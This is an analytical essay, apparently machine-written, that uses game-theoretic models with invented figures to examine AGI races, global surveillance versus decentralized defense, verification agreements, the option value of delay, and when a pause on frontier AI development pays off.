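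Suppose, again with invented figures, that I is 8, D is 200 and π is 0.8. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 60. At a V of 30, the leader gets 24 − 40 − 8 = −24 and the follower gets −40. A state that is sure its rival will deploy should therefore deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling D to 400 widens the range of V in which this happens, because the threshold for a positive expected value rises to 110 while the threshold for preemption stays at 10.

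Tan's condition for being in the region holds only when S is zero, and one of his derivatives has the wrong sign. Neither mistake affects the winner-takes-all result.

Concern about safety can make the race worse. If a player believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by D times the difference in probability. Tan calls this the "saviour premium." In the example, a state that puts the probability of safety at 0.8 for its own AGI and 0.75 for its rival's adds 200 × 0.05 = 10 to the value of leading. That is more than the sunk cost, so the state would deploy first even if safe AGI brought it nothing. Both states may reason this way, although they can't both be the safer one.

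Tan also considers a planner who counts the harm to both players and deploys only when V exceeds 110. He proposes two ways to bring the players closer to that threshold. A regulator could make the leader privately liable, ideally for twice D, by requiring a deposit before deployment that the leader would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. He concedes that no one could deposit twice the damage from global ruin, but he thinks smaller deposits would still help. The players could also agree to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower about 45 percent would raise the preemption threshold to 110, and an equal split would remove the reason to preempt.

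He expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He also doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. Both players might then raise their estimates of D, but D cancels out, and a higher D gives a player that trusts itself more than its rival a reason to hurry.

### What depends on shared ruin

Tan's central result holds only if the follower suffers as much as the leader. If the follower suffered only half the harm, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 10 to 35, and doubling D would then raise it to 60. In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first avoids the disaster, so a worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive.

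The result also holds only if the rival is likely to deploy. A player in the suicide region prefers leading to following, but it would do better still if nobody deployed, because it would get zero instead of −24. Tan's comparison of leader and follower omits this possibility. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the shared cost likewise cancels if the rival is certain to accelerate, but it counts in full if the rival holds back. Shared ruin can therefore make joint waiting stable if each side expects the other to wait.

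That expectation could still collapse if V is likely to rise until deployment is worthwhile for the leader. Each player may then try to move first, and the race can unravel back into the suicide region. Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, and he leaves the value of being able to delay for later work. His model therefore explains how a rational state could deploy a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that rivals must.

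Evidence from current policy doesn't settle the matter either. A Lowy Institute article applies the argument to Washington and Beijing, claiming that both understand the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Tan points out that the two countries accelerated while researchers were warning of catastrophe. But leaders would also accelerate if they thought the researchers were wrong.

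Neither the incentive to seize a large prize nor the case for sharing it depends on shared ruin. This matters for surveillance because its abuse would not harm everyone equally. In the two-bloc example, the bloc in control gets 50 and its rival gets 20. The motive for preemption there is fear of living under the other bloc's system, and it involves no cancellation.

### Imposing control and releasing a capability

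A single actor could settle the choice for everyone by imposing surveillance on the world, or by releasing a dangerous capability so widely that surveillance no longer works. Imposing surveillance is much harder. A bloc would have to build the system, operate it for years and overcome every state that refused to join, including states with nuclear weapons. It gets 50 for committing alone only if it succeeds. If resistance reduced this to 40, a bloc should not commit unless it thought the probability of its rival committing was above two-thirds.

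One person with a copy of a file may be enough to release a capability, which is the problem behind Bostrom's unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories hold the file and each has an independent 1 percent chance of releasing it during the wait, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With 100 laboratories, the chance rises to 63 percent.

Shared ruin is more plausible here than with surveillance, since an engineered pandemic could kill the people who published the recipe along with everyone else. Tan's reasoning would then apply to a laboratory that was sure a competitor was about to publish. Its silence would not prevent the harm, so it might as well publish first and take the credit. The same reasoning would not excuse a laboratory that thought its competitors would stay silent.

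A release would also affect how governments treat each other, because it raises q and so lowers the level of suspicion at which a bloc should commit to surveillance. Two governments that were willing to wait might therefore start racing because a company in a third country became careless.

A bloc might release a capability on purpose. If it learns that its rival has begun building surveillance, it gets 20 by doing nothing and 35 by joining the race. If it could make surveillance impossible by spreading the capability, both blocs would have to rely on decentralized defense, which is worth 40 on present evidence, so it would prefer release. Either bloc would also prefer release if both had already committed. Threatening release might deter a rival from committing, but carrying out the threat would leave the world unprotected if offense dominates. A bloc that valued the failure of decentralized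 defense at −900 instead of 0 would not take that risk.

### Verification and binding agreements

Because joint waiting is already stable in the two-bloc example, the blocs mainly need assurance that neither is building in secret. Suppose inspectors detect a secret start with probability v, early enough for the other bloc to begin building too, so that each gets 35. Inspection then makes cheating less profitable and less harmful to the other bloc. A bloc should wait unless b, the probability it assigns to its rival trying to cheat, exceeds a threshold, which inspection raises from 4/7 to (4 + 3v)/7. If inspectors catch 80 percent of secret starts, the threshold is about 91 percent.

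Inspection also helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where committing alone was worth 80. A cheater can then expect 80 − 45v, which is less than the 70 from joint waiting if v is above about 22 percent. Joint waiting becomes stable, though each bloc still needs some trust in the other. All this depends on inspectors finding the system before it starts working, but a state could build much of it from cameras and computers it already uses for other purposes.

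Tan warns that verification reassures a state when it shows that a rival is years from success, but can have the opposite effect later. A state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Abraham and colleagues find a similar pattern in a repeated version of their game, in which countries punish acceleration by accelerating permanently themselves. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and the punishment works only if countries can detect cheating. Governments therefore have good reason to agree on inspections before anyone is close to building AGI.

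A binding agreement could change the payoffs directly. If a bloc lost 15 for committing, waiting would be at least as good as committing whatever the other bloc did. The penalty would be hard to collect from a bloc that had just gained control of the world's surveillance, so Tan wants the money deposited in advance. The blocs could instead agree to jointly control any system that either builds. If each then got 35 whenever anyone committed, neither would gain by committing before the other. The agreement would have to give each bloc real power over the system, because a promise to share control later would be easy to break.

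None of these measures would stop a third party from releasing a dangerous capability. An agreement to slow development might give governments more time before a release, but it would have to cover every laboratory capable of the work. Inspectors can count data centers and visit laboratories, but they may be unable to tell that an employee has taken a copy home. Two powerful governments may be able to keep the choice about surveillance open by reassuring each other, but preventing a release also depends on everyone else who holds the capability, including people the governments don't know about.

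## What it is worth paying to keep both choices open

Keeping both choices open usually has drawbacks. Inspectors need salaries, society loses the benefits of research that laboratories hold back, and attacks may succeed while governments are still deciding. A government should therefore postpone the decision about surveillance only while these drawbacks stay below a certain limit.

### The maximum price of delay

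Governments should accept losses during the wait only up to the amount by which waiting is worth more than committing now. Suppose surveillance is permanent (φ = 0) and the probability of foreclosure, q, is 0.5. With the other invented numbers as before, waiting is worth 70 − 30 × 0.5 = 55 and committing now is worth 50. Governments should therefore build surveillance now if they expect to lose more than 5 by waiting.

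Measures that make waiting safer also have a maximum price. If laboratory controls cut q from 0.5 to 0.2, waiting is worth 64, so the controls are worth 9. Now suppose constitutional safeguards have already raised φ to 0.5. Committing to surveillance now is then worth 60, and governments facing a q of 0.5 would not wait. The controls would still make waiting worth 64, but that is only 4 more than committing now. They are worth less than half as much as before because the alternative to waiting has improved.

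The same limit applies to the safeguards. When q is 0.5, raising φ from 0 to 0.5 increases the value of committing now from 50 to 60. But without the safeguards, governments would have waited and got 55, so they gain only 5.

In general, governments should pay for a measure only as far as it raises the value of the best available course. If waiting and committing now are worth W and C without the measure, and W′ and C′ with it, then

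maximum price = max(W′, C′) − max(W, C).

A small improvement can therefore be worth nothing. When φ is 0.5, waiting is the better choice only if q is below one-third, so money spent on cutting q from 0.5 to 0.35 is wasted.

Governments also can't add up the values of different measures. The controls alone are worth 9 and the safeguards alone are worth 5, but the two together are worth only 9, because governments with a q of 0.2 would wait with or without the safeguards. The safeguards could still be useful as insurance. If the controls had an even chance of failing completely, and governments would know before choosing whether they had failed, adding the safeguards would be worth 2.5.

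### Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities

Slower diffusion lowers q. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, combines it with better defenses against pandemic weapons. Esvelt warned that on current trends, tens of thousands of skilled people would within a decade have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. He proposed delaying the development and misuse of pandemic pathogens while building systems that reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections.

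The plan depends on doing these things together. If nobody improved detection or defense in the meantime, delay would only postpone the day when thousands of people could start a pandemic. Likewise, in the running example, governments that learn nothing while they wait never do better than the 50 they would get by building surveillance now, so cutting q gains them nothing.

For AI, the policy researcher Helen Toner has proposed using what she calls adaptation buffers. A leading company usually reaches a new capability some time before it becomes cheap enough for many others to reproduce. Toner would use this interval to prepare society for the capability's spread, since she doubts that anyone can prevent it for long. An adaptation buffer therefore doesn't lower q by itself. Governments could lengthen the buffer by persuading developers not to publish model weights, but only until a less cautious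 developer caught up and published its own. Open-weight models lag closed ones by months, which may be long enough to repair software but is far too short to build global surveillance.

### Safeguards, trials and protective technology

Expiry dates and divided control raise φ, although, as Section 702 showed, a surveillance program can outlast the law that authorized it. One drawback is that they might end surveillance while people still need it. Governments that expect to build surveillance early benefit most from these measures, while those that can safely wait gain almost nothing.

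*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a firm that can install an AI system now, wait for better technology, or pay for a small pilot and decide later. The pilot is better than waiting only when the skills the firm gains from it are worth more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot, because the firm sees how the technology develops whether or not it runs one. Governments should likewise judge a trial of vaccines or monitoring software by what it would teach them that they would not otherwise find out.

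Better trials and slower diffusion increase each other's value. Suppose foreclosure is equally likely in both worlds, surveillance is permanent, and the wait ends with a signal that may be wrong. Cutting q from 0.5 to 0.2 is worth 9 if the signal is always right, 6 if it is right 80 percent of the time, and nothing if it is right 60 percent of the time. Improving the signal's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent is worth 4 when q is 0.2, but only 2.5 when q is 0.5, because foreclosure more often prevents governments from using the signal. A government that pays to slow diffusion should therefore also pay for research during the extra time.

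If it can afford only one of faster learning and slower foreclosure, the better choice depends on how dangerous waiting is. If building is immediate, and decisive news and foreclosure each have a yearly rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 55, as before. Either doubling the rate of learning or halving the rate of foreclosure raises this to 60. But if catastrophes that surveillance would have prevented also occur at a yearly rate of 1 percent, waiting is worth 52.4. Faster learning then raises its value to 58.1, and slower foreclosure to 56.3. Faster learning helps more because it also shortens the time during which people are exposed to attack.

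In Tewari's model, firms also have a reason to put off full adoption when technology is improving quickly. A system installed today may capture only part of later progress, so a firm that commits early can be stuck with an outdated design. Governments could face the same problem with surveillance. If researchers found a way to monitor threats while protecting privacy, as Nielsen hopes, governments might be unable to add it to a system they had already built. They would lose less by committing early if the system's design allowed such upgrades.

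Protective technology improves decentralized defense itself. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, recommends protective equipment that people can trust to block transmission, along with germicidal lights and ventilation to prevent indoor infections. These measures could make defenses more likely to hold, or save some people when defenses fail. If q is 0.5 and surveillance is permanent, raising the probability that defense dominates from 0.4 to 0.5 would be worth 7.5. Leaving that probability at 0.4 but raising the value of a failed defense from 0 to 25 would be worth the same amount.

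The table compares the measures when q starts at 0.5. The sizes of the changes are invented, so the table doesn't show which measure is best in practice.

| Measure | What changes | Maximum price if φ starts at 0 | Maximum price if φ starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower diffusion | q falls to 0.2 | 9 | 4 |
| Expiry dates and divided control | φ rises by 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Defenses that hold more often | Probability of defense dominance rises to 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
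| Defenses that limit the damage | Value of a failed defense rises to 25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The table doesn't show that protective technology keeps its value after foreclosure. Once surveillance is impossible, governments gain nothing from slowing diffusion further or from planning how to dismantle a system they can't build. But defenses that raised the probability of defense dominance from 0.4 to 0.5 would still raise the value of their position from 40 to 50.

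### Two option arguments about AI regulation

People who write about AI policy already use option reasoning, but they reach opposite conclusions. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Will Rinehart uses it to argue against passing AI bills. Regulators have a real option, he says, because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. The value of a new rule must therefore include any loss of flexibility. Rinehart thinks the loss from waiting is small because governments already have many tools, including consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

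Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid detailed rules for now. They warn that regulation is hard to change and that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, a vetoed California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

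But Winter and Bullock think governments must start preparing immediately by collecting information from AI developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing advanced models, helping companies secure their model weights and hiring many more experts. Governments could then regulate competently if the need arose. Winter and Bullock point out that a regulator without staff or information may need years before it can use its authority, whereas Rinehart assumes that regulators can already act whenever they choose.

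In the running example, this preparation would shorten the time governments need to build a response. If foreclosure comes in year 10, cutting that time from five years to two raises the value of waiting until the last safe start date from 57.9 to 61.0, so the preparation is worth up to 3.1. Standby surveillance would save even more time, but it would risk what Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism.

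Rinehart leaves out irreversible harm and proliferation, which amounts to setting q to zero. The net value of waiting is then 20(1 − φ), which is never negative, so it is unsurprising that he favors waiting. He mentions existential risk and says that detecting it matters more than preventing it. That may be right if governments can still respond to what they detect, but detection helps little if the danger is a set of published weights that nobody can recall.

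Winter and Bullock consider this kind of loss when the cause is theft. They argue that a company with secure weights can delay the release of a dangerous model, but loses that choice if a foreign government has already stolen a copy. They don't discuss a company lawfully publishing the weights. That is just as permanent, and even a government with excellent testers could only describe a model that people had already downloaded. Preventing such a release might require restricting developers, which is the kind of measure they want to postpone.

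Winter and Bullock are more careful about the opposite danger, that a government might abuse its new capacity. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and prefer measures such as safety testing that help governments protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them. They also apply option reasoning to deregulation, since a law that forbids regulation can close off choices too. In 2025 Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws, originally for ten years, before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress would have found it hard to reverse.

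Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they put almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital that governments should devote to keeping options open. They say that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted can still be worthwhile. This is reasonable for money, since a 5 percent chance of gaining 9 in the running example is worth 0.45, an enormous sum if 100 stands for the value of a free and secure civilization. But political capital is scarcer. By their count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill that improves an option nobody would use may displace one that would change which course is best.

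### When a pause pays

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress at the frontier of AI. According to the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Amodei argued that this could allow another year or two for safety research and testing. Whether the extra time would be worth it depends on how much progress safety researchers make each month and how much danger people face in the meantime.

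Gan turns this into a condition. He measures danger by cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let A be the hazard still to come if development continues, and w the hazard per month of keeping the current AI model in use during a pause. Let m be the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month, where each small gain lowers all later hazard by about the same fraction. A short pause reduces risk if

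mA > w.

Gan illustrates this with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent if development continues at full speed. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. A year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan chose m to reproduce the group's own estimate, so this figure is not evidence that a pause would work so well. His model is more useful for showing what determines whether a pause helps. For example, after about 16 months of development, a pause raises the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the total hazard remains to be prevented.

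If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure, assuming the company resumes at its old pace. If its computing power grew during the pause, it could pass through the remaining stages faster and spend less time with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points for this reason, even without learning. He warns that a pause could instead add risk if rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous.

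Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, which makes it hard for a regulator to promise both safety and speed. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year, the time a rival might need to catch up. Development can then take at most 30 months. In Gan's scenario, researchers need at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough, even with all the company's computing power. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, researchers need more than 30 months, and the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

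Gan also estimates how much customers would lose. A regulator that can rule out only safety research productivity below 69 percent of the assumed level can keep both promises with a policy that loses customers 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They would get no service for the first two and a half years. If the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed level, customers would need to lose only 4.1 percent. Evidence about the productivity of safety research therefore reduces what customers lose by waiting and makes the wait more useful.

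Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a different cost of waiting. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who can have a risky operation now or hope for a safer one later. People die of disease and old age every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could prevent most of these deaths. If P is the probability that launching it would kill everyone, and safety work reduces P at a yearly rate r, waiting increases average life expectancy when

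rP > 0.025(1 − P) − 0.0007.

The left side is how fast the probability of catastrophe, P, falls. On the right, 0.025 is the assumed yearly death rate before the launch and 0.0007 is the rate after a successful one. Waiting is worthwhile only if the initial risk is high and safety work progresses reasonably fast. If P starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about nine years. If the work cuts it by 90 percent a year, the best delay is under two years, because most of the benefit comes early. If progress is only 1 percent a year, or if the initial risk is only 5 percent and progress is 10 percent a year, the best delay is zero.

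These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that including them could justify even very long delays if those delays lowered the risk of extinction. He also describes an earlier model by Damon Binder that compares the risk of launching with the background risk of other catastrophes. In that model, waiting a year to raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 percent is worthwhile only if the background risk that year is below about 1.1 percent. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder wrote that he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

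Bostrom and Gan also differ on when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so he would often move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause works best at the beginning. Starting much later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early loses much of its relevance. If research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best start is month 9.2, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

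That is a small gain, and a late pause is less suitable for capabilities that can leak. Gan's model represents the rival only as a deadline, and neither he nor Bostrom calculates the chance that someone copies the system while researchers study it. A finished pathogen or set of weights can escape from a laboratory in a way that an unfinished one can't, so pausing only once it is finished could raise q.

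A badly designed pause can cause either of the irreversible losses that governments want to avoid. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a powerful control apparatus that moves the world toward totalitarianism. He also warns that a pause on AI might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, beyond any government's control, which would be a form of foreclosure.

These dangers reduce how much governments should give up to keep both choices open. Suppose controls cut q from 0.5 to 0.2, but in a defense-dominant world there is a one-in-four chance that they become permanent surveillance, which leaves people with 50 instead of 100. That risk lowers the value of waiting from 64 to 59. The controls are then worth 4 instead of 9 if φ is zero, and nothing if φ is 0.5.

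Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause voluntarily and use up its lead. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates the current lead at only a few months, so the pause could last no longer than that without rivals' cooperation.
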